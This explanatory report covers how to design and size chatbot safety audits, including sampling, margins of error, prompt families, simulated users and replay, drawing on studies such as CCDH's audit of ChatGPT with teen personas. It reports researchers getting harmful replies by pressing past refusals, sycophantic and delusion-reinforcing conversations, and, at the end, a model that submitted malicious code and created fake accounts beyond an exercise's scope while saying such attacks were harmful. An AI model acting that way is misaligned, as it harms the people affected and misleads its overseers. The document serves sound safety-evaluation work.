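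Automatic similarity scores may miss contradictions between replies. Rover and colleagues at first described the varying answers as equivalent in meaning because an automatic measure of similarity gave them more than 0.97 out of 1. For a revised version in May 2026, they took ten cases in which answers about air pollution and respiratory health disagreed and gave them to a judge model, a language model that sorts or scores another model's replies. The judge model classed five of the ten as real contradictions, although their similarity scores were just as high.

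Ten cases chosen for their disagreement can't show how common contradictions are, and the judge model may have made mistakes. But the cases are a good reason not to rely on similarity scores in a safety audit.

### Should chatbots be deterministic?

Thinking Machines Lab treats nondeterminism as a bug to fix. Joshi and colleagues think this is the wrong goal, and their argument is strongest for safety. If an auditor uses greedy decoding and the most probable reply is safe, the audit measures zero risk, no matter how often normal sampling produces harmful replies. In the example with two openings, the audit would find no failures, but a user who regenerated the answer ten times would have a 40 percent chance of getting the compliant opening at least once.

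Joshi and colleagues also report experiments, but they describe the values in one table as "simulated" in its caption, so the numbers are weak evidence. The argument doesn't depend on them, because it follows from how greedy decoding works.

However, this argument counts against greedy decoding, not against reproducible arithmetic. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero. It accepts a seed with each request, so repeating a prompt with the same seed gives the same reply, while changing the seed gives a new random sample. An auditor who tested the chatbot in the example with 200 seeds would expect about ten compliant openings. She could report the rate and replay each of the ten exactly.

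Engineers value determinism mainly because it lets them replay a run exactly. Suppose a developer changes a filter after a harmful reply, runs the prompt again and gets a safe answer. Without determinism, she can't tell whether the change worked or the model just happened to produce a safe answer this time. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Joshi and colleagues accept that use but object to making determinism the norm for products and for evaluation.

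Xin and colleagues note that outsiders currently can't verify a model's output by running the request again. If they could, a company would find it harder to dismiss a damaging transcript as a forgery, because anyone with the same model, settings and seed could regenerate it. Public chat products generally don't let users set a seed, so an auditor who gets a harmful reply from one has to save the evidence immediately and run the prompt many more times to learn how common such replies are.

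## How many times must a conversation be run?

How many runs an auditor needs depends on the claim. One run can be enough to show that a chatbot can behave unsafely, but showing how often it does so, or that it is safe, requires many. CCDH's audit of ChatGPT is a good example for working out the numbers because it includes both long conversations and a large set of single replies, and CCDH published enough counts for outsiders to redo the arithmetic.

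### The "Fake Friend" audit

In July 2025, researchers at CCDH opened three ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds in the United States. Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and worked through them in conversations of up to two hours. They then sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53 percent) harmful.

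For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate queried the model "Chatgpt-4o-latest" at a temperature of 1. A researcher read every reply and marked it harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it also contained a warning. A second researcher checked the marks, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 66 percent of replies about eating disorders harmful, along with 50 percent of those about substance abuse and 44 percent of those about suicide and self-harm.

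In the API test, 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful reply at least once in 20 tries. In the conversations, 45 did, although CCDH held each conversation only once. CCDH suspects that hidden instructions in the product made it more compliant. Another possible reason is that the researchers pressed on after refusals, for instance by saying a request was "for a presentation". ChatGPT then kept giving harmful answers with few reminders. The replies within a conversation therefore depend on one another, so 20 replies from one conversation provide much less evidence than 20 separate conversations.

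So CCDH repeated its prompts, but not its conversations. Holding all three conversations 20 times would have taken up to 120 hours.

### The margin of error

The textbook 95 percent margin of error for a percentage is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of observations. With 638 harmful replies out of 1,200, the margin is 2.8 percentage points, which suggests a true rate between 50 and 56 percent.

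But the formula assumes that the observations are independent. A pollster who asked 60 people the same question 20 times each wouldn't have polled 1,200 people. Replies to the same prompt also resemble each other, since some prompts nearly always get a harmful answer and others never do. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

$$D = 1+(m-1)r$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per prompt and $r$ measures how alike the runs are. If replies to the same prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, $r$ is 0. If each prompt always gets the same verdict, $r$ is 1. Suppose $r$ is 0.5. With 20 runs per prompt, $D$ is then 10.5, the 1,200 replies are worth about 114 independent ones, and the margin grows to 9 points.

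CCDH's counts imply that $r$ is higher than that. All 638 harmful replies came from 36 of the 60 prompts, and 89 percent of the 720 replies to those 36 were harmful. $r$ is lowest if the 36 prompts all drew harmful replies equally often, and even then it is about 0.75. The 1,200 replies are then equivalent to about 79 independent ones, and the margin of error is 11 points. If $r$ were 1, the margin would be almost 13 points.

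With $r$ at 0.75 and a rate of 53 percent, more prompts would have helped far more than more runs:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Total replies | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 12.6 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 11.3 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 11.0 |
| 240 | 5 | 1,200 | 5.6 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 2.8 |

The 1,140 replies after the first 60 narrowed the margin by less than 2 points, but they showed that the failures weren't flukes, which a single run of each prompt could not have shown.

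Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of reasoning to language-model benchmarks. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ reflects differences between questions and $V_{\text{within}}$ reflects differences between runs of the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, in which the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run of each cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

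Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In one example, greedy decoding makes the model always right or always wrong on each question. This triples the variance between questions, which more runs can't reduce.

Repeats are more valuable when an auditor compares two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answered the same benchmark questions, differences between runs usually contributed more noise than differences between questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both models, so much of its difficulty cancels out in the comparison, whereas none of it cancels out in a single rate like CCDH's. Auditors can do either calculation with software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluations with repeated answers.

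### Beyond 60 prompts and three personas

The 11-point margin describes how far the rate might have moved if CCDH had used 60 other prompts of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider range of questions like them. If CCDH's claim covers only its own 60 prompts, differences between prompts don't add uncertainty and the margin is at most about 1.4 points. The textbook margin of 2.8 points is therefore too wide for a claim about those 60 prompts and much too narrow for a claim about similar prompts in general.

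The same problem affects the comparison between topics. The harmful rate was 22 points higher for eating disorders than for suicide and self-harm, with 400 replies on each topic. But if $r$ is 0.75 within each topic, 400 replies give only as much information as about 26 independent ones, and the margin of error on the difference is 26 points. A different set of 20 prompts per topic could have reversed the order.

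Running the conversations more times doesn't make the results generalise beyond the three personas. If Bridget, Sophie and Brad were a random sample of vulnerable teenagers, their three rates would put the average for all such teenagers anywhere between 25 and 82 percent. Running each prompt 2,000 times would leave that range about as wide, because it comes from the differences between the three personas. They also aren't a random sample, because CCDH chose them to represent some of the most severe harms. And each persona had a separate topic, so it is impossible to tell whether a rate reflects the teenager or the topic.

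News coverage left out most of these limits. In *Education Week*, Vilcarino's (2025) headline was that AI gave harmful advice "Half the Time". That figure comes from 60 prompts that researchers wrote to probe for harm and sent through an API, without the product's extra layers or an account registered to a 13-year-old. Almost none of the prompts mention the user's age. A reader could easily take the headline to mean that half of what teenagers hear from ChatGPT is harmful.

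### When nothing goes wrong

Many case audits have only a handful of runs, and the chatbot often behaves well in all of them. If a behaviour occurs at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 5 percent and 20 runs, that chance is 64 percent, so more than a third of auditors who did 20 runs would miss the problem.

A chatbot with a failure rate of 14 percent would get through 20 runs without a failure about 5 percent of the time. So after 20 clean runs, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this limit, which here is 15 percent.

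The textbook margin is useless in this situation, because it shrinks to zero when there are no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to it for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the formula depends.) In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

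$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. For one failure in 20 runs, the textbook formula gives a range from −5 to 15 percent, and a negative failure rate is impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 1 to 24 percent. For no failures in 20, it runs from 0 to 16 percent. The upper end is a little above 14 because the interval is two-sided and leaves only a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.

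The Wilson interval also assumes independent observations, so it is too narrow for pooled results from repeated prompts. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

### The 95 percent threshold

Common Sense Media expects a chatbot to detect at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures, but its account of its methods doesn't specify how many disclosures a test must include. A chatbot that detected 19 out of 20 would meet the standard, but the Wilson interval for its true detection rate runs from 76 to 99 percent.

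An auditor needs 59 runs without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the true detection rate is at least 95 percent. A product with a true rate of exactly 95 percent would get through 59 runs without a miss only 4.8 percent of the time, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. With 58 runs, the chance is slightly above 5 percent.

Good products often fail this test. One that detects 99 percent of disclosures would miss at least one disclosure in 59 runs, and so fail, about 45 percent of the time. The auditor can allow some misses if she does more runs. Allowing one miss in 93 runs, or four in 181, gives the same confidence as allowing none in 59. The 99 percent product would pass the 181-run test about 96 percent of the time. The auditor has to choose the test before she starts, because adding runs after each miss would give a poor product extra chances to pass.

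If she sends the same disclosure 59 times, she learns only how the chatbot responds to that disclosure. To draw conclusions about crisis disclosures in general, she needs 59 different ones, preferably written by several people who know how teenagers talk about crises.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) recommends much smaller numbers of runs, at least three per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for decisions about deployment. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. The possible verdicts were refusal, partial help and compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got different verdicts in different runs. For one model, a single run matched the majority verdict 92.5 percent of the time, three runs 95.1 percent and ten runs 97.8 percent.

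The recommendation is sensible for finding out what a model usually does. But if a model complies with a dangerous request in four runs out of 20 and refuses in the rest, the majority verdict is refusal, which leaves out the four runs that matter most to a safety audit. Larsen's percentages also make larger samples look slightly better than they are, because the runs in each sample are among the 20 that determine the majority.

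Larsen found that verdicts were most stable for requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 such requests. CCDH's results are consistent with this, since most of its prompts seem to have failed nearly always or never. On such topics, a few runs may be enough to classify a prompt, and the auditor can spend the remaining time on new prompts.

### Rare failures and millions of users

A failure too rare for a case audit to find can still happen every day. Suppose a chatbot mishandles one in 10,000 conversations about self-harm. An auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that high, but if users have 100,000 such conversations a day, about ten would go wrong daily. For this reason, Common Sense Media treats a given failure rate as more serious in its ratings when a product has millions of users than when it is a niche one.

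Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single run can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each, at a temperature of 1. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one reply per request with greedy decoding, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 replies per request, 74 percent got at least one. The number of runs also changed which model looked safer, because Llama answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first but more after 1,000 runs.

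A judge model sorted these replies, and with so many of them, even a tiny error rate matters. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, at random, would mark 63 percent of perfectly safe requests as having produced harm. The general result is still believable, because a model that draws tokens at random gives most replies some small probability. The exact percentages deserve more caution. All five models are also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

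Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures without running millions of tests. They start from each query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and distinguish three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold.
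- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if each query runs once.

Two chatbots can have the same average failure rate and still differ on these measures. For example, one might fail half the time on one of 1,000 queries and never on the others, while another fails 0.05 percent of the time on every query. Both average 0.05 percent. The worst-query risk is 50 percent for the first and 0.05 percent for the second, but the aggregate risks are much closer, at 50 and 39 percent. A skilled auditor might find the first chatbot's problem in an afternoon by guessing the right prompt, but would almost certainly never see the second's.

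Jones, Tong and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so they could extrapolate from a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it is less useful to a case auditor, who rarely has hundreds of queries. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real users' queries, and a case auditor's don't. A case audit can find failures that depend on an unusual situation, but it can't show that a product is safe when millions of people use it.

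### Runs that go unreported

All of these calculations assume that the auditor counts every run. Suppose she publishes one transcript with a serious failure. If it was her only run, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is 2.5 to 100 percent. If she picked the same transcript from 200 runs and the other 199 had no serious failure, the interval is 0.01 to 2.8 percent, which barely overlaps the first.

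Stopping at the first failure has a similar effect. If an auditor repeats a prompt until it fails once, then reports one failure in that number of runs, her reported rate will average about 16 percent when the true rate is 5 percent, because sequences that happen to fail early produce very high figures. She can also inflate a rate before the count begins by trying out prompts and dropping those that produced no failures.

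CCDH avoided the first two problems in its API test by running every prompt 20 times and counting all the replies. The conversations left more room for choice. *Fake Friend* explains that when ChatGPT suggested a follow-up, the researchers accepted if they thought it could lead to new harmful content. This is a reasonable way to look for failures, and CCDH is open about it. But the times it reports, such as the first harmful advice within two minutes, show how fast a determined tester can get harmful advice, not what a typical teenager would encounter. ChatGPT also often gave helpful information, such as a crisis hotline, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

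In the foreword, CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, calls the harmful outputs "reproducible, statistically significant, and easy to elicit". The API results support the claim of reproducibility for the 36 prompts that failed. "Statistically significant" has no clear meaning here, since CCDH didn't compare the 53 percent with anything in that test.

### Choosing the number

Official guidance offers little help with safety audits. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves out adversarial testing, including automated tests of refusals. The arithmetic does suggest some minimums:

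| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can do this | One authentic run, plus about 20 repeats to show whether it is common or rare |
| It does this at a certain rate on one prompt | About 100 for a margin of 10 points, or 400 for 5 points |
| It fails less than 5 percent of the time | 59 with no failures, 93 with at most one, or 181 with at most four |
| It fails at a certain rate on a whole class of requests | At least 100 different prompts with three to five runs each |
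| A particular event in the conversation leads to the failure | At least 20 conversations with the event and 20 without it |
| One system fails more often than another | About 140 independent runs of each to detect a difference between 5 and 15 percent |

The figure for class-wide rates gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points if prompts vary as much as CCDH's did, and it applies only to the kinds of user and situation that the prompts cover. Twenty conversations with the event and 20 without it are enough to detect only a large effect. If none of the 20 without the event fails, at least five of the 20 with it must fail before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 140 runs give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and an auditor who uses the same prompts for both systems may need fewer.

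Even 20 runs of a two-hour conversation may be impractical, but three are still worth doing. If all three fail, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the conversation's failure rate is above 37 percent, which is strong evidence that the problem is common. If none fails, the rate could still be as high as 63 percent.

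## How much do wording, persona and the course of the conversation change the result?

Repeating a prompt shows how much the replies vary by chance, but only for one wording from one kind of user. Other users will ask for the same thing in different words, reveal more or less about themselves, and argue when the chatbot refuses. To find out whether a failure depends on these details, an auditor has to change them and compare the results.

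### Small changes of wording

Early studies found that models could react strongly to details a person would barely notice. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. How well a format worked on one model did not reliably predict how well it worked on another, so a test that gives two models the same arbitrary format may favour one by accident.

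The answer format of a test can also affect the result. The Political Compass Test, which researchers often use to measure models' opinions, has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The four possible answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, so a model that would normally decline to take sides has to pick one. Röttger and colleagues made the test the case study of *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) because most tests of models' values use multiple choice. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still used the format because its experiments on personas needed millions of responses, and open-ended answers would have taken too much computing. Case audits collect open-ended answers like those users get, but only a few of them.

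Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, measured the effect of rewording separately from the effect of chance. They had a model sort texts into categories, for instance tweets by Republicans and by Democrats. To measure chance, they ran the same prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts. To measure the effect of wording, they had a paraphrasing program write ten versions of the prompt at each of 25 settings, which ranged from close paraphrases to very loose ones. Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often the classifications differ with how often they would differ if the model had assigned the categories at random:

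$$\alpha = 1-\frac{\text{actual disagreement}}{\text{disagreement from chance alone}}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Repeating the same prompt with GPT-3.5 gave an alpha above 0.8, which many researchers consider very good, on most tasks. Alpha fell quickly on several tasks when the prompt was paraphrased, even if the paraphrases were close. A newer model gave more consistent results, except when predicting people's votes from profiles that left out their party and ideology. A prompt can therefore look reliable when repeated word for word but still give different results when reworded.

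### Prompt families

A safety auditor can apply the same idea with a prompt family, a set of differently worded prompts that ask for the same thing. Suppose she writes six versions of a question about extreme fasting, runs each 20 times, and gets 0, 1, 2, 3, 14 and 16 harmful replies. The overall rate is 30 percent. If the wording made no difference, nearly all the counts would fall between 2 and 10.

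She can split the variation into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)+\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2$$

Here $J$ is the number of wordings, $p_j$ is the harmful share for wording $j$, and $\bar p$ is the overall share. The left side is the total variation among single replies, 0.21 in this example. The first term on the right is the variation within wordings, about 0.106, and the second is the variation between them, about 0.104. The wording accounts for about half the total, though a small part of the second term is chance, because 20 runs give only an estimate of each wording's true rate. With one run per wording, every $p_j$ would be 0 or 1 and the first term would be 0, so all the variation would seem to come from the wording.

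Next she should read the replies to the two wordings that failed most often. Perhaps both wordings say the request is for a school presentation, as CCDH's researchers also told ChatGPT. To test whether this reason matters, she can add it to the other four wordings and remove it from these two.

Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, tested 11 health questions in two versions, one neutral and one with an added phrase about having seen a social media influencer do something. Each of three OpenAI models answered every version 20 times, giving 1,320 answers, and the added phrase made the answers harder to read. Scherr calculates that the 1,320 answers provide only as much information as 29 to 163 independent ones, depending on the measure, because answers on the same topic resemble each other. This matters less for comparing the two versions, since every topic had both.

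The auditor should write the family of prompts before testing and report every one. Barrie and colleagues prefer automatic paraphrases because they make it harder for researchers to keep only the prompts that work well. But their program garbled some prompts, and in a safety audit a slight change in wording can alter the request. Changing "How long can a person fast?" to "How long can I fast?", for example, suggests that the user is at risk. Someone who hasn't seen the results should check that all the versions ask for the same thing.

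### Ninety readings of a footnote

*Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026) combined close reading with planned changes to a prompt. Its topic is unrelated to safety, but a case auditor could copy most of the design.

Simons asked GPT-5 to interpret a footnote in a 1975 paper on citations. The footnote credits Price with introducing a distinction that Gilbert and Woolgar "then reiterated". Gilbert later suggested that the footnote could be a veiled reprimand for using the distinction without crediting Price.

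GPT-5 first classified the footnote 30 times from its text alone and labelled it "supplementary" every time. Simons then gave 15 of these outputs to new instances of the model, together with the full papers, and asked each for five different interpretations. The six versions of the prompt either led the model through four steps or asked for the interpretations directly, and contained no examples, examples that suited the footnote, or examples that suited it badly. Simons ran each version 15 times, which produced 450 interpretations from 90 runs.

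Simons read all 450 interpretations and first tried to give each a single theme. Many combined several ideas, so Simons instead listed 21 recurring moves and marked which ones each interpretation contained. A regression then estimated how much each prompt choice changed the frequency of each move. It accounted for the five interpretations from one run not being independent.

The four-step prompt made some moves about authority and intellectual lineage 6 percentage points more common, and readings of the footnote as justifying a flexible use of terms 9 points less common. With the well-suited examples, the suggestion that the footnote played down Gilbert and Woolgar's views appeared 9 points more often in GPT-5's interpretations. Eight interpretations described the footnote as a guide for readers new to the subject, all from prompts whose examples had mentioned references for students. Several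 other moves were about equally common under every prompt.

With 21 moves and three effects for each, about three of the 63 estimates would look significant by chance, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Auditors may learn more from the fact that none of the 450 interpretations called the footnote a reprimand, even though GPT-5 noted in 41 of the 45 four-step runs that Gilbert and Woolgar hadn't credited Price for the distinction. Simons suspects that training for agreeable answers is part of the reason. Six prompts written by one person can all miss the same thing, which is a good reason to have several people write a prompt family.

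In a safety audit, the two prompt structures could become two versions of the user, one who mentions being 13 and one who doesn't. The three sets of examples could become three reasons for asking. The auditor would read all 90 replies and list recurring patterns, such as a warning followed by the dangerous details. Each version of the user would have 45 replies, so the margin of error on the difference between them could be up to 21 percentage points, and the audit could detect a strong effect of age but not a subtle one.

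### Who the user is

A single persona is enough to compare chatbots, but only for one kind of user. For example, 404 Media reported that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models with one invented user who had delusions.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots with 30 simulated users, one for each combination of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) and six intents, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. A language model played each user in three conversations of up to ten turns with each chatbot. A judge model scored the 810 conversations from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

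Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Even users with OCD got more concerning replies when they tried to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky plan. Mentally healthy users with the same six intents got much safer replies, so intent alone doesn't explain the results.

The persona also affected how the chatbots compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to 1 throughout, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied more with the user. The two Grok models behaved much like the others towards users with OCD but far worse towards users with mania. An auditor who tested only a persona with OCD could have concluded that the chatbots differed little.

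About three-quarters of the variation in scores came from differences between combinations of user and chatbot. The rest was chance variation between the three repeats of each combination. Three repeats are few for any single combination, but the averages for a vulnerability or a chatbot are based on dozens of conversations.

Replies generally became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some got worse gradually, some went wrong early and stayed that way, and others recovered. A test of the first reply alone would have missed the gradual cases. But the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the increase is partly due to their persistence and may be steeper than in ordinary use.

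### What the user does next

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how a teenager's reaction changes what the chatbot does next. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenager. When the chatbot offered help, refused a request or asked about something the teenager hadn't mentioned, the researchers copied the conversation and gave the teenager a different reply in each copy. After a refusal, for example, the teenager might accept it in one copy and push back in another.

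The scenarios had 983 variants in all. The researchers ran them on 18 models through APIs, with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and included instructions for protecting teenagers. A judge model applied 22 safety criteria to the resulting 32,555 conversations. The failure rate was 43.3 percent without the prompt and 24.9 percent with it.

In these figures, a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of that scenario's roughly nine branches, so the figures are higher than the share of conversations that went wrong. If nine branches each had an independent 10 percent chance of failure, the chatbot would fail the scenario 61 percent of the time. The effect is smaller in practice because real branches share part of their history, but the rates for single branches were still much lower than the scenario rates. Without the prompt, chatbots failed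 19.9 percent of the time when the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7 percent when the teenager declined it. Another audit with fewer branches could report a lower overall rate for the same chatbots.

The prompt about the user's age helped much more with some problems than with others. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, though many of those replies improved only to a partial pass. When the teenager showed signs of suicide risk without mentioning suicide, the failure rate was 52 percent with or without the prompt, so an auditor can't assume that registering an account to a minor will solve that problem.

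Pushing back after a refusal raised the failure rate on several criteria. The increases, in percentage points, were:

| Criterion | Without the teen-aware prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnosing a mental health condition | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Giving personal medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnosing a physical condition | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Because the branches share the same history, the difference is good evidence that the teenager's response matters. This evidence covers only conversations in which the chatbot set a limit, since otherwise the teenager had nothing to push back against. Each variant also seems to have been run no more than once per chatbot and condition. The averages are informative because they cover thousands of comparisons, but any single pair of branches could differ by chance. *SAFE-Teen* includes one such pair, in which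 a chatbot diagnosed depression after repeated requests but not when the teenager accepted its first answer. An auditor with only that pair would have to run both branches many more times to tell whether the teenager's response made the difference.

### Fixed scripts and decision rules

Copying a conversation is one way to deal with a problem with all multi-turn tests. Fixed messages stop making sense once the chatbot's replies differ, but if the auditor responds naturally, nobody can repeat the test exactly. Simons similarly notes that discussing a text with a chatbot is harder to reproduce than a scripted procedure and easier for the user to steer.

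With a *fixed script*, the auditor writes all the user's messages in advance and sends them in order, whatever the chatbot replies. This works better for a user who reveals a situation bit by bit, since "I haven't slept since Friday" fits after almost any reply, than for an argument, where each message has to answer the one before. The auditor should decide beforehand how to judge that a conversation has stopped making sense, and report how many did, because leaving them out could bias the result. For example, if the chatbot refuses early, later messages that assume it complied won't make sense, so the discarded conversations will often be the safe ones.

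*Decision rules* let the tester respond to the chatbot's replies within set limits. For example, if the chatbot refuses, the tester asks again and says the information is for school. If it refuses a second time, she says she is upset that it won't help. If it offers follow-ups, she accepts the first. She stops after 12 turns. CCDH's researchers instead used their own judgement about which follow-ups to accept, and another team might have chosen differently.

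Rules need definitions, because two testers may disagree about whether a reply with a warning and a partial answer is a refusal. The auditor can have both testers classify the same 20 replies before the audit begins. She can also supply exact sentences for each branch, which turns the rules into a script with several paths. But real users do things the rules don't cover, and those may be the cases the auditor most wants to find.

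### Simulated users

A language model can play the user and follow rules at a scale people can't. In SAFE-Teen, the model playing the user received an opening message and a series of checkpoints, such as a fact to reveal later. It based each new message on the current checkpoint and the chatbot's last reply, for up to 20 exchanges. Two chatbots could therefore get differently worded messages but face the same situation.

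Mock and colleagues had clinicians blindly compare two possible simulators. The clinicians rated the chosen one, GPT-5.6 Terra, "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. No teenagers checked the messages. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 doctors rated simulated messages and called only 1 percent "clearly artificial". However, a believable message isn't necessarily typical of what users write.

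A simulated user is also nondeterministic, and its provider may change or withdraw the model behind it. Another auditor therefore needs the simulated user's exact version, settings and instructions. Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 instead of Claude models as both the simulated user and the judge. The average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which was still the lowest of any chatbot. Since the chatbot was the same, the increase must come from the new simulated user, the new judge or both.

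### Replay from a recorded turn

Replay avoids diverging conversations by starting from a recorded one. An auditor with API access can choose a turn in the transcript, send the model everything up to and including the user's message, and collect a new reply. She repeats this perhaps 20 times, then changes one message and does it again.

With this kind of access to Bing's model, for example, someone could have replaced the messages in which Roose kept pressing a subject and counted how often the declaration of love still followed.

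The resulting rate applies only to that history. If 18 of 20 replays fail but only one conversation in 50 reaches that point, this route leads to failure in about 2 percent of conversations. The auditor still needs to run new conversations from the beginning to estimate how often users reach that point.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used replay to look for causes. In about 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored 7 or more. They rewrote the user message before it to be calmer, then generated the reply again. The new reply was clearly safer. In a second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was also safer, and a difference remained over five turns. In both experiments, they also generated a new continuation from the unchanged history. This control is essential because a reply chosen for being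 unusually bad tends to be milder on a second try anyway.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages and asked each model to answer every user message in turn. Before each new message, they restored the original history, so a model never continued from its own earlier answers. This method keeps the user's messages coherent, but it can't show whether a better answer would have changed the rest of the conversation.

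When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it produced delusional or sycophantic replies much less often than in the transcripts. The conversations had been chosen because they were harmful, so some improvement was likely by chance. The original chats may also have used a different snapshot of the model, a system prompt or memories of other chats. A milder replay is therefore weak evidence that the original transcript was unusual, and no evidence that it was false.

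The amount of conversation history matters too. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 produced more delusional replies when it received more of the earlier conversation. In 2025, *The New York Times* worked with a much longer transcript, from a conversation in which ChatGPT had led Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. According to Fortune (2025), the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman gave long excerpts to other chatbots to see how they would respond, including one in which Brooks said he hadn't eaten that day (summarised in Longreads, 2025).

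A test without the history would have been much easier to pass. When Brooks himself took his theory to Google's Gemini, Gemini's reply put the chance that the theory was real close to zero, probably because Gemini had not seen the earlier conversation. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told the reporters that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that their replies have become absurd.

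An auditor can also rebuild a whole situation instead of restarting from one turn. The UK AI Security Institute did this after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports actions outside the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran simulated versions of the exercise, in which the model could not harm anyone. The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so an auditor who had only asked would have been falsely reassured.

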